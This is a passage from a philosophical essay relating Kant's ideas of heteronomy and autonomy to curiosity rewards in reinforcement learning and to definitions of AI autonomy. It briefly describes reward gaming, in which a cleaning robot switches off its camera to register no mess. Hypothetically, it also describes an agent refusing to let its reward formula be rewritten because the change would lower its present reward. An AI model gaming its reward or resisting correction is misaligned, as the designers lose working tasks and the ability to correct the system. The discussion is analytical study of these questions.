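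Once the program adds the two parts of the reward, training uses only the total, so a reward of 0.6 from the book changes the policy exactly as a reward of 0.6 from the hunt does. Kant's comparison with gold, whose source does not matter to someone spending it, fits this agent better than it fits most people.

The agent illustrates what a chooser would be like if Kant's claim about people were true, but it does not confirm the claim, because nothing in his account corresponds to β. Kant thinks that pleasures already share a scale, since they all affect the same vital force. But points in a game and prediction errors come in different units, so someone has to choose an exchange rate before the program can add them.

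### Goals that do not fit one sum

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the claim that a single quantity lies behind every goal. The *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge more caution about this hypothesis. They rely on a proof by Michael Bowling and others that a standard reward function can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns how preferences treat earlier and later outcomes.

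The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two experiences, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel and colleagues doubt that this always holds, and ask what scale anyone would use to compare a walk on the beach with eating breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

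The numbers for the book and the hunt help distinguish finding two things equal from being unable to compare them. At β = 1 the agent is indifferent, and adding 0.01 to the hunt's reward makes it choose the hunt. A person who has no common measure for reading and hunting may remain just as undecided when offered a slightly better horse.

Another axiom, independence, rules out some common attitudes to risk. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain million and a gamble that offers an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Offered an 11 per cent chance of one million or a 10 per cent chance of five million, many of the same people then take the chance of five million. No assignment of values to these amounts makes both choices maximise expected value. If getting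 nothing has value 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 times the value of one million is more than 0.10 times the value of five million, and the second choice implies the opposite.

These results count against Kant's first remark on Theorem II, which assumes that anyone who chooses for enjoyment can place every pleasure on one scale, but not against his claim that desire-based principles are heteronomous. Abel and colleagues suggest that designers could also describe goals by constraints or logical conditions. A constraint such as "Never let the battery fall below 10 per cent" is not a sum, but it still depends on somebody wanting a working robot.

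Kant denies that everything belongs in one sum. In the *Groundwork*, he says a thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if it has no equivalent (4:434–435). Skill and diligence have a *market price* because they serve people's needs. Things that please our taste without serving a need, such as wit and a lively imagination, have an *affective price*. The pleasure of exercising one's mind probably belongs with these, so even the most refined curiosity has a price. Keeping a promise on principle has a dignity, and Kant says nobody can bring that dignity into "computation or comparison" with a price without violating it.

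Suppose a designer wants an agent to return borrowed maps and gives it a reward of 5 for returning one on time. Keeping the map for further study gives a curiosity reward of 0.6 multiplied by β. The agent returns the map at β = 1 but keeps it at β = 9, where the curiosity reward is 5.4. The designer can raise the reward for returning the map to 500, but a large enough β will still make keeping it more rewarding, so even a very large reward does not give the promise to return it a dignity in Kant's sense.

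### Heteronomous in the narrow sense

If these agents have any principles at all, their drives make them heteronomous in the narrow sense, in which a will takes its law from a desired object. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude the same about artificial agents in general. They argue that such systems follow hypothetical imperatives that programmers choose and encode for the happiness or pleasure of users, so the user's happiness is an external factor that determines the system's "will". According to White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, Ryan Tonkens reached a similar conclusion in 2009, when he compared the machine's fixed guidance to an "unchallengeable inclination".

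Both arguments add considerations that Kant's definition does not require. A curiosity reward may serve no user's happiness, as when an agent explores a game without any score. If the agent had a will, its principle would still be heteronomous, because that principle would rest on an object. Tonkens's word "unchallengeable" concerns whether the agent can do otherwise, and Kant thinks people who can do otherwise still adopt heteronomous principles.

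Manna and Nath also need the encoded commands to be imperatives *for the machine*. But an imperative applies to a being that can understand it and still fail to obey. A line of code that adds 1/√N to a total is part of the process that produces the agent's behaviour, not an instruction to the agent about what it ought to do.

### Heteronomous only in the wide sense

A drive in a system without maxims would be heteronomous only in the wide sense, as the tides are, since the system would have no will that could take its law from something other than itself. Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker support this verdict in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They find it implausible that robots act on their *representation* of a rule, which Kant requires of a will, even though people naturally describe robots as acting on programmed or learned rules. In their view,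 robots follow rules blindly, as non-human animals follow instinct.

Most curious agents don't use their reward formula when they act. During training, the reward changes the weights of the policy network, but the network takes in only an observation and puts out probabilities of actions. If someone deletes the reward program after training, the agent goes on acting as before. The formula explains the agent's behavior in the way that natural selection explains why a cat chases things that move, and neither the agent nor the cat needs to think of that explanation to act.

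Some agents use the drive each time they choose. The agent in the three rooms compares its expected rewards before it moves, and MAGELLAN, the language-model agent, keeps updating its estimates of progress as it picks goals. But nothing in either program corresponds to a thought that a room or goal is good to choose, one that the agent could examine and give up.

Kant thinks that a being could have maxims and reason about them very well without being capable of morality. In a note to the *Religion* (6:26), he imagines "the most rational mortal being in the world", which still needs incentives from objects of desire to determine its choice. It might reflect perfectly on how to obtain the greatest sum of these incentives without suspecting that there is a moral law. This being is very close to an ideal reward maximiser, except that it reflects and chooses. Its principles would all be heteronomous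 in the narrow sense, although it would have no law of its own reason to neglect. The agents that engineers have built so far with these formulas also pursue the greatest sum, but they do not reflect on what to do.

### Not a desire at all

A third verdict is that the drive is not even an inclination, because the agent feels nothing. In his chapter of the Kim and Schönecker volume, Dieter Schönecker argues that practical reason cannot be artificial because it depends on feeling. On his reading of Kant, beings with contrary inclinations recognise through the feeling of respect that the moral law binds them. He then adapts Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, so the physical facts did not include everything. Schönecker thinks that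 feelings also have this felt quality and that computers lack it, so computers cannot understand what it is for a law to bind them.

The story of Mary does not show that computers lack feelings. If all the physical facts about a brain leave out what its owner feels, a complete description of a computer might leave out its feelings too. Schönecker admits that if minds arose from unconscious matter, they could perhaps arise from computers. He thinks this very unlikely because even a single living cell is extremely complex, and a computer is so primitive by comparison that we have no more reason to credit it with a mind than we have to credit a sewing machine with one. This judgement depends on how consciousness relates to complexity, and nobody has a settled theory of that. He also sees a difficulty in holy beings, who on Kant's account will the good without any feeling of respect, so feeling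 cannot be necessary for every will.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, gives a different reason for denying that software agents have desires. He defines a desire by its role in generating action from within. He argues that almost any trace can store information if something can decode it, but that motivation requires more. Coherent behaviour in living things grows out of the constant small fluctuations in their own matter. A digital computer works only because its circuits filter out such fluctuations as noise, so on Kiefer's account the simulated agent has no source of movement of its own.

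Kiefer does not object to the formulas. He takes drives such as *empowerment* to describe something real about living things. Empowerment is the amount of information an agent's actions carry about what happens next:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) measures how varied the resulting situations are, and H(S|A) measures how uncertain they remain once the action is known. If two buttons reliably open two different doors and the agent presses each half the time, the difference between the two quantities is 1 bit. If each button opens one of the doors at random, the outcomes vary just as much, but the difference is 0. On Kiefer's view, a living thing whose physical processes realise such a pattern is motivated, but a program that calculates the number is not.

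He thinks that, because of this lack of motivation, we should expect some agents to obtain their reward without doing what the designer intended. A cleaning robot whose reward depends on registering no mess may switch off its camera. Ines, by contrast, would refuse a hypnotist who offered her the feeling of having solved her puzzle, because she wants to know why the street bends. The robot's reward doesn't distinguish a clean room from an unseen mess unless a designer builds that in. But this flaw in the reward doesn't show that the robot has no motivation, since people also cheat on tests that measure the wrong thing.

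Kant's terms partly support the third verdict. He defines inclination by its dependence on feeling (4:413), so an agent that feels nothing has no inclinations, and if self-love aims at agreeableness, the agent's drive cannot belong to self-love. But heteronomy does not require inclination, since Kant also finds it in Wolff's ideal of perfection. An agent that felt nothing but deliberately adopted its reward as the final ground of its maxims would still be taking its law from an object. So whether computers could be heteronomous does not depend on whether they feel.

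The second verdict best fits the curious agents in the experiments. Their drives are heteronomous in the way natural causes are, but the agents have no maxims that could be heteronomous in the narrow sense. The third verdict may also be true, but the second does not depend on it.

### Goals in words and a weight of its own

Some agents built on language models write their goals down. Suppose one writes in its notes, "I practise whatever I am improving at", and then does so. That sentence looks much more like a maxim than a bonus of 1/√N does, but it might only describe behaviour that has some other cause. If changing the sentence changes what the agent does, and the agent drops the goal when someone points out a good reason against it, it is harder to deny that the agent acts on a principle.

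This evidence would not be conclusive, but neither is the evidence about people, since Kant says in the *Religion* that we cannot always observe even our own maxims (6:20). If the agent does act on its sentence, the first verdict applies, because the sentence makes improvement the ground of what the agent does, and so the maxim is material. Giving the agent something closer to a will would therefore make "heteronomous" a more accurate description of it.

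Letting the agent choose β would not give it a law of its own. Suppose it can pick any positive β before choosing between the book and the hunt, and tries to maximize its total reward. The book gives a reward of 60 at β = 100 and 600 at β = 1,000, so the agent should raise β without limit, but the larger reward has no bearing on whether reading is worth more than hunting.

A sensible rule for choosing β, the weight on curiosity, needs a measure that β cannot inflate. The designer might tell the agent to choose the β that leads to the most outside reward after a thousand steps. If reading teaches the agent where to hunt, it may set β at 2 for the first hundred steps and lower it later. The agent has chosen the weight, but only for the sake of outside reward, so curiosity is just a means to that reward. If the designer instead tells it to choose the β that leads to the most learning, outside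 reward becomes the means. In both cases, the designer settled the agent's aim before the agent chose β.

### Rewriting the reward

An agent might also be able to rewrite its reward formula. Suppose the agent rewarded for prediction error, which stays in front of the noisy screen, considers switching to a reward for learning progress. It needs some way to judge the proposal.

The agent could use its present reward to decide whether to accept the new formula. The screen gives a prediction error of 1.0 at every step, while the puzzle, where the new formula would send the agent, gives 0.3 at the next step and probably less later. The agent would therefore lose at least 0.7 per step by its present reward, so it would refuse. If it accepted some other change because that change promised more prediction error, prediction error would still be the final ground of its choice.

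The agent could instead judge the change by the proposed reward. Learning progress is 0.2 at the puzzle and 0 at the screen, so the change is good by that measure. But a formula that gives a reward of 1 for standing still would also pass this test, since the agent would get the most reward under it by standing still. An agent that judged each formula by that formula's own measure would have to accept nearly all of them.

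A third possibility is that the agent chooses by a separate standard, such as "prefer the reward that leads to the most accurate knowledge". That might be an improvement, but this standard too names an object, and the agent could ask why it should adopt it. Otherwise the agent must choose without any ground, for instance by a random draw. Then the new formula has no more authority than the one the agent gave up, and another draw could replace it.

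Kant argues in the *Groundwork* that if I ought to do something because I want something else, there must be another law in me by which I necessarily want that other thing, and this law in turn needs an imperative to limit it (4:444). He also argues that a will which makes universal laws cannot depend on an interest, because it would then need a further law to test whether that interest was fit to be universal (4:432). Adding steps that each rest on another object does not end the regress, since the same question arises about each one.

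In Kant's view, only a formal principle stops the regress. Suppose someone returns a borrowed map because she cannot will that everyone keep what they borrow. Her reason doesn't appeal to anything she wants, so nobody can undermine it by asking why she has a certain desire. Someone can still ask whether her principle should hold for everyone, but that question applies the same test her principle has already passed.

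A formal principle can explain why it binds us without appealing to a further ground of authority, but it does not explain why anyone adopts it. In another note to the *Religion* (6:21), Kant says that the ground for adopting a good or an evil maxim must always lie in a further maxim, so we never reach a first one. He concludes that the ultimate ground of the choice is inscrutable to us.

A critic who denies practical laws will say the regress needs no such ending, because an agent's reasons may stop at the reward it happens to have. But this critic has already accepted that having a particular reward obliges nobody.

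Better calculation will not lead the agent from its reward to a formal principle. Kant says of the supremely rational being that if the moral law were not given from within, no amount of clever reasoning would produce it (6:26). However many times the agent revised its reward by the expected total, it would only arrive at a different sum to maximise.

Designers could give an agent a formal test instead. Schönecker thinks that a machine could check whether a maxim contradicts itself when everyone adopts it. Benossi and Bernecker object that a law in a robot, whether hard-wired or learned, would ultimately come from an "alien hand" (5:101). But if Kleingeld and Willaschek are right that people did not make the Moral Law either, this objection would also count against human autonomy. The more serious difficulty is the agent's reason for acting on the result. If it gets a reward of 1 for passing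 the test and returns the map for the sake of that reward, it is like Ines returning the map so that the collector will lend her another. To act on a formal principle, it would have to return the map because keeping it could not be a law for everyone, whether or not it got a reward.

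## The engineer's inside and outside compared with Kant's

An agent may return a map because its program rewards it for doing so. Whether it is then pursuing something of its own depends on where we draw the line between the agent and everything else. Engineers have drawn this line in at least five ways, for practical purposes such as setting up a learning problem or deciding who is responsible for an assistant's mistakes. The same drive can be inside the agent by one line and outside it by another.

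### Goals from within

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno defined autonomous agents as those whose goals are "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". The goals come from the agent's motivations, which Luck and d'Inverno later defined as any desires or preferences that can lead to goals. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, quote the 1995 definition as typical of artificial intelligence research, which they think mistakes independence for autonomy.

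A novelty bonus seems to be enough to make an agent autonomous by this definition. The agent picks the corridor as its next goal because of its own bonus, and no other agent sends it there. Ines meets the definition just as easily. Luck and d'Inverno call motivations "non-derivative", and Kant could agree that Ines's delight in finding things out does not derive from any further aim. But for him this is why the delight cannot bind anyone, since nothing obliges a person to feel it.

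Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, propose equating autonomy with being autotelic, which means generating one's own goals. They start from the same Greek words as Kant and take autonomy to mean deciding one's own rules. A "truly autonomous" agent, which decides what to do without any constraint, even from ethics or people's needs, would in their view be useless and perhaps dangerous. They settle for a weaker notion, in which the agent chooses its own goals but a teacher can influence its choices, for instance by changing how often it picks each goal.

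Kant would not call the unconstrained agent autonomous. If it does whatever it likes, it takes its principle from its desires, and having no teacher does not change that. Hooker and Kim make a similar point about a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and defends the answer as his autonomous choice.

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) draw a finer division between three meanings of "autonomous". A robotic laboratory that forms hypotheses, tests them and forms new ones without human feedback is *self-driven*, though people still prescribe what it does. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables is *authentic*, because its behaviour comes from what that particular cat has learned. The third meaning is Kant's, which they describe as governing oneself by self-made rules.

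Ines's curiosity is authentic, since she acquired it through her own work. But Kleingeld and Willaschek reject the reading of Kant on which autonomy means following self-made rules. If a woman makes it her rule to step over every crack in the pavement, the rule is entirely her own, but Kant would still ask what ground she has for it.

### The decider and its environment

In reinforcement learning, the *agent–environment boundary* separates whatever learns and makes decisions from everything else. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually belong to its environment, as do a person's muscles and bones.

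The reward also lies outside the agent, even when the agent's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to set it at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, so the agent may still know exactly how the reward works, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

Someone might object that rewards don't exist in the outside world and arise only in a creature that cares about what is there. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, agrees that all reward signals arise within the organism, even when a pat on the head triggers them. But he counts only the component that learns from reward as the agent. The rest of the animal or robot is the agent's *internal environment*, which includes the *critic*, the part that turns situations into reward signals.

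Barto places Ines's curiosity inside her but outside the part of her that decides. On Kant's view, too, her curiosity is inside her but foreign to her will.

Barto and Kant still count different things as internal. In some methods, a second critic learns to predict how much reward will follow, and a rise in its prediction then acts as a reward. Barto puts this critic inside the agent. In the same way, Ines might come to feel pleased at the sight of the archive door because of the deeds behind it. Kant would keep this pleasure outside the will, because it gets all its force from her pleasure in the deeds.

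Sutton and Barto also allow the boundary to move. A driver's actions could be described as pressing the accelerator, twitching a muscle, or choosing where to go, and they ask students whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one description over the others.

A program that learns an Atari game usually shrinks the screen image first, and we can count this step as part of the environment or part of the agent. Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that many algorithms behave identically either way, but that what we can prove about them depends on the choice.

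In Jiang's smallest example, a program meets one of two situations with equal probability. It has only one action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program cannot tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If we count two situations, each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. A standard guarantee, with errors from limited data set aside, then promises an average reward of at least

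0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

If we count one situation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. The program earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

Jiang's examples concern how a program processes its input, but the same holds for a curiosity bonus. The bonus changes the policy in the same way whether we draw the agent's boundary to include the novelty counter or exclude it. Kant's boundary around the will cannot be a modelling choice like this. If a theorist could decide whether Ines's curiosity fell inside her will, the theorist could also decide whether it was fit to be a law for her neighbour.

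### Internal and intrinsic

The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci distinguish doing something for its inherent satisfaction (intrinsic motivation) from doing it for a separate outcome (extrinsic motivation). In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan complain that roboticists often confuse this distinction with the one between rewards that arise inside the organism and rewards that arise outside it.

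They describe three children doing their homework thoroughly. One wants to avoid his parents' sanctions, so his motivation is external and extrinsic. Another believes the work will get him the job he dreams of, so his motivation is internal but still extrinsic. The third enjoys maths problems as much as a video game, and his motivation is both internal and intrinsic.

Kant would say that all three act on material principles, because each child does his homework for something he wants. A fourth child might find the homework dull and know that nobody will check it, but do it because he promised to. His motivation is internal, but he doesn't do the work for enjoyment or for an outcome he wants. He comes closest to what Kant calls taking a practical interest in an action, and neither "intrinsic" nor "extrinsic" describes him well.

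Oudeyer and Kaplan suspect that Ryan and Deci's distinction can be circular, so they offer another, based on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what they mean. A drive to seek any kind of surprising situation would therefore be intrinsic, but a drive to seek food would not, although hunger is as internal as curiosity.

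Treating sensor readings alike "regardless of what they mean" is different from setting the object aside, as Kant's formal principle does. A robot that ignores whether a sensor reports temperature or battery level still has an object, namely surprise. Kant's test depends on meaning, since Ines has to know what borrowing is to ask whether everyone could keep borrowed maps.

### Who put the drive there

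*Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2021) uses Kant's word, stating that any heteronomy in an agent's development or creation would make its motivations extrinsic. People put the formulas into robots, so a robot's intrinsic motivation is "actually extrinsic" and only reproduces what organisms genuinely have.

Their experiment therefore measured how the robot seemed to people. Each of 24 participants met a small robot that in one condition acted from a drive to make its sensor readings both varied and predictable, and in the other reacted to people without adapting. Participants rated the robot as warmer when it had the drive.

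For Kant, whether a principle is heteronomous depends on the ground for adopting it, not on whether someone produced the drive behind it. Suppose one girl is curious by temperament and another because her parents set out to make her so. If both adopt the maxim of following their curiosity because they enjoy it, their principles rest on the same ground, and Kant would call both heteronomous. Scheunemann and colleagues would have to explain why the second girl's curiosity is still genuine, perhaps by saying that her parents encouraged something already there.

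It is also hard to say who made a drive when nobody wrote its formula. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separated the designer's goal from the agent's reward and searched for the reward that best served the goal. In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only when it reached the worm's square. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

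| Bird | Worms per 10,000 steps (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.1 |
| Moving at random | 60 |
| Best reward found by the search | 745 |
| Better planner that remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

The best reward the search found gave a weight of only 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. The bird ate far more with this reward, which made it something like curious.

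Scheunemann and colleagues would presumably call this curiosity extrinsic, because people set up the search for their own purposes. Natural selection can produce a similar drive without a purpose, and they treat organisms' motivation as genuine. Their distinction therefore depends on whether someone intended the drive, but no premise of Theorem I concerns that.

### Who can call the agent off

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) classifies agents by whether they work under a *mandate*, not by where their goals came from. A person who gives an agent a mandate authorizes it to act for them within limits, and can withdraw that authority. An agent with a mandate is *delegated*, and any other agent is autonomous, even if its goals came from outside. A coding agent working on a developer's task is therefore delegated, while a game-playing program that trains against itself is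 autonomous. The owner of an autonomous agent can still shut it down.

The scheme is theoretical, and Ferreira reports no experiments. It seems useful for its purpose of keeping an assistant answerable to the person it serves. But suppose the town hires Ines to write the history of the street, under a contract it can end at any time. She becomes a delegated agent, although she was an autonomous one the winter before. Neither her curiosity nor her reason for returning the collector's map on Friday has changed.

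### Five cases

The table applies all five lines, plus Kant's, to four drives and the moral law. "Inside" means that the drive or principle belongs to the agent under that line.

| Case | Generated within | Changeable at will | Where it arises, and its kind | Not put there by people | Mandate | Kant's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human curiosity | Inside | Outside | Internal, intrinsic | Inside | No bearing | Outside |
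| Hand-coded novelty bonus | Inside | Outside | Internal, intrinsic | Outside | No bearing | Outside |
| Evolved reward for eating | Inside | Outside | Internal, not intrinsic | Inside, unless people ran the search | No bearing | Outside |
| Reward the agent can rewrite | Inside | Inside | Internal, kind depends on the formula | Outside, if people built the agent | No bearing | Outside |
| Moral law | Not a goal | Outside | Internal, not intrinsic | Inside | No bearing | Inside |

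Every entry in the mandate column is the same because a mandate concerns the whole agent and its relation to someone else. Most of the artificial agents have no will for a drive to be outside of, so for the artificial agents Kant's "outside" means that the drive could not be a law for a will that adopted it.

Of the engineers, only Sutton and Barto agree with Kant about the first three cases. They put the drive outside the decider because the decider cannot change it, whereas Kant puts it there because the drive cannot supply a law.

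The two reasons differ when the agent can rewrite its reward. By Sutton and Barto's rule, such a reward is inside the agent, but it can no longer define a task. Hooker and Kim quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's remark, in their textbook on artificial intelligence, that an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could be perfectly rational just by deluding itself. Whatever standard the agent uses to choose among rewards becomes its real task, and the agent has not chosen that standard.

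Suppose Ines had a switch that turned her interest in streets on and off. By the engineers' rule, her interest would then belong to the part of her that decides. For Kant nothing important would change, because the switch would give her neighbour no reason to read deeds. Ines would be bound less than before, since she could escape any rule about old handwriting by turning off her interest.

### Why the moral law falls outside the engineers' agent

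Nobody can change the moral law at will. On Kleingeld and Willaschek's reading, people author neither its content nor its force. If we apply Sutton and Barto's rule literally, the law is therefore part of Ines's environment, along with her muscles and the archive's opening hours. For Kant, however, the law is the only one of the five cases that is inside.

Sutton and Barto could reply that they meant their rule only for the parts of a learning problem, so it does not apply to the moral law, which is not a situation, an action or a reward. That is fair, but the literal rule is also too broad for machines. An agent usually cannot alter the learning rule that turns its experience into new weights, yet nobody counts that learning rule as part of the environment, because without it there would be no learner. So something can belong to a decider because the decider could not function without it.

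A defender of curiosity may say the same about reward, since a learner without any reward would have nothing to learn from. But the learner needs only some reward, not any particular one. A designer can replace a novelty bonus with points for eating worms and keep the same learning rule, just as two people can both want to be happy but want different things.

Kant's moral law resembles the learning rule in that nobody can swap it for another. But an agent cannot fail to follow its learning rule, while people break the moral law every day, so the law is not a mechanism that runs in them. Kleingeld also denies that the law is a condition of all practical reasoning. If she is right, we can't show that the law is inside the will by arguing that nobody could decide anything without it. Kant would have to say that it is inside because it is a principle of pure reason, and that answer depends on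 his claim that we are conscious of being bound by it.

### Must a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

Hooker and Kim want engineers to adopt a notion of autonomy derived from Kant, and they conclude that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical.

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it, in addition to whatever physical causes explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
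3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

A mosquito's bite has only causes, but a man who holds his breath to stop his hiccups also has a reason. The third step assumes that if a reason justifies my action, it justifies the same action for anyone to whom it applies. Someone who lies for convenience must accept that everyone may do the same, but then nobody would believe such lies and they would not work. Other lies pass this test. When office workers told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was, they only wanted to avoid giving the family away. They would have succeeded even if everyone with that reason lied and the police believed nobody.

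The argument confuses explaining an action with justifying it. If a man says he lied to a ticket inspector because it was convenient, we understand why he did it. His reason would stop working if everyone acted on it, which counts against it as a justification but not as an explanation. Elsewhere, Hooker and Kim set a low standard for explanation, accepting that a driver who avoids a safe bridge because it makes him nervous has a coherent reason.

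They also say that unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. A thief would then have done nothing he could answer for, which is Sidgwick's worry. Kant says that a free will is the same as a will *under* moral laws (4:447), and a thief is under them too. A machine that was autonomous in Kant's sense would therefore be bound by the moral law, but it might still break it.

This weakens Hooker and Kim's suggestion that we can protect ourselves from smart machines by making them truly autonomous instead of merely independent. If a machine that harms people just doesn't count as autonomous, the definition does not protect anyone. A machine that actually tested its plans and dropped the ones that failed would help, but Hooker and Kim admit that building one is extremely daunting.

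Hooker and Kim say that an autonomous machine needs no feelings, sympathy or intellectual curiosity, only the formal properties of agency. Kant could agree. But suppose a machine has a curiosity drive and acts on the plan "If a place is new to me, and I would wrong nobody by entering it, I go in." Everyone could act on this plan, so the machine can pass their tests and count as autonomous. Kant would call the plan permissible but still ask why the machine adopted it. If it did so because it likes new places, its principle is as material as Ines's after she adds "as long as I wrong nobody".

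Their most useful advice is to test the real plan behind a set of rules. They imagine a designer who lets an ambulance use its siren on non-emergency trips and writes a separate rule for each route and time of day. Each rule applies so rarely that it would do no harm if everyone followed it. But the real plan is to use the siren whenever it saves time, and if every ambulance did that, drivers would ignore sirens. Kant's test faces the same problem, because we have to apply it to the maxim a person really acts on.

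Hooker and Kim add in a note that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour and not a reason for it. A bonus of 1/√N is a cause in the same way, which supports the view that most curious agents have no maxims.

### The task of learning as much as possible

Open-ended learning robots are the strongest candidates for autonomy by the first of the engineers' lines, because they keep finding new goals for themselves. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) rank robots by how much they decide. They exclude a driverless underground train, which only follows fixed rules. The lowest rank is for systems that find their own way to a goal someone else has set, the next is for systems that set themselves sub-goals, and the highest is for robots that go on acquiring knowledge and skills throughout their lives. Even these robots, they remark, have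 the assigned "meta-task of learning as much as possible". In a footnote they reserve the setting of final goals for human or full autonomy.

The remark is right about the agents engineers have built with these drives. A language-model agent that chooses among 25,000 goals according to its learning progress does not decide whether that progress matters. Van Lier and colleagues add that general rules of thumb may fix only the form of a robot's behaviour and leave its content open. This sense of "form" is looser than Kant's, because it would make even the principle of happiness formal.

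"Assigned" may be slightly misleading, because one can assign a task only to someone who could take it up or neglect it. The robot has its task because it is made that way, much as Ines has her liking for old deeds.

The footnote credits people with more control over their ends than Kant does. Kant thinks every finite rational being by nature wants to be happy, so a person who plans her life around what interests her is also choosing sub-goals under an end she did not set. Choosing a different final end would not make her autonomous either, since she would need a ground for the choice. On Kant's account, Ines differs from the robot in that she can ask whether she may keep the collector's map past Friday, and give it back if the answer is no, however much she still wants to learn from it.
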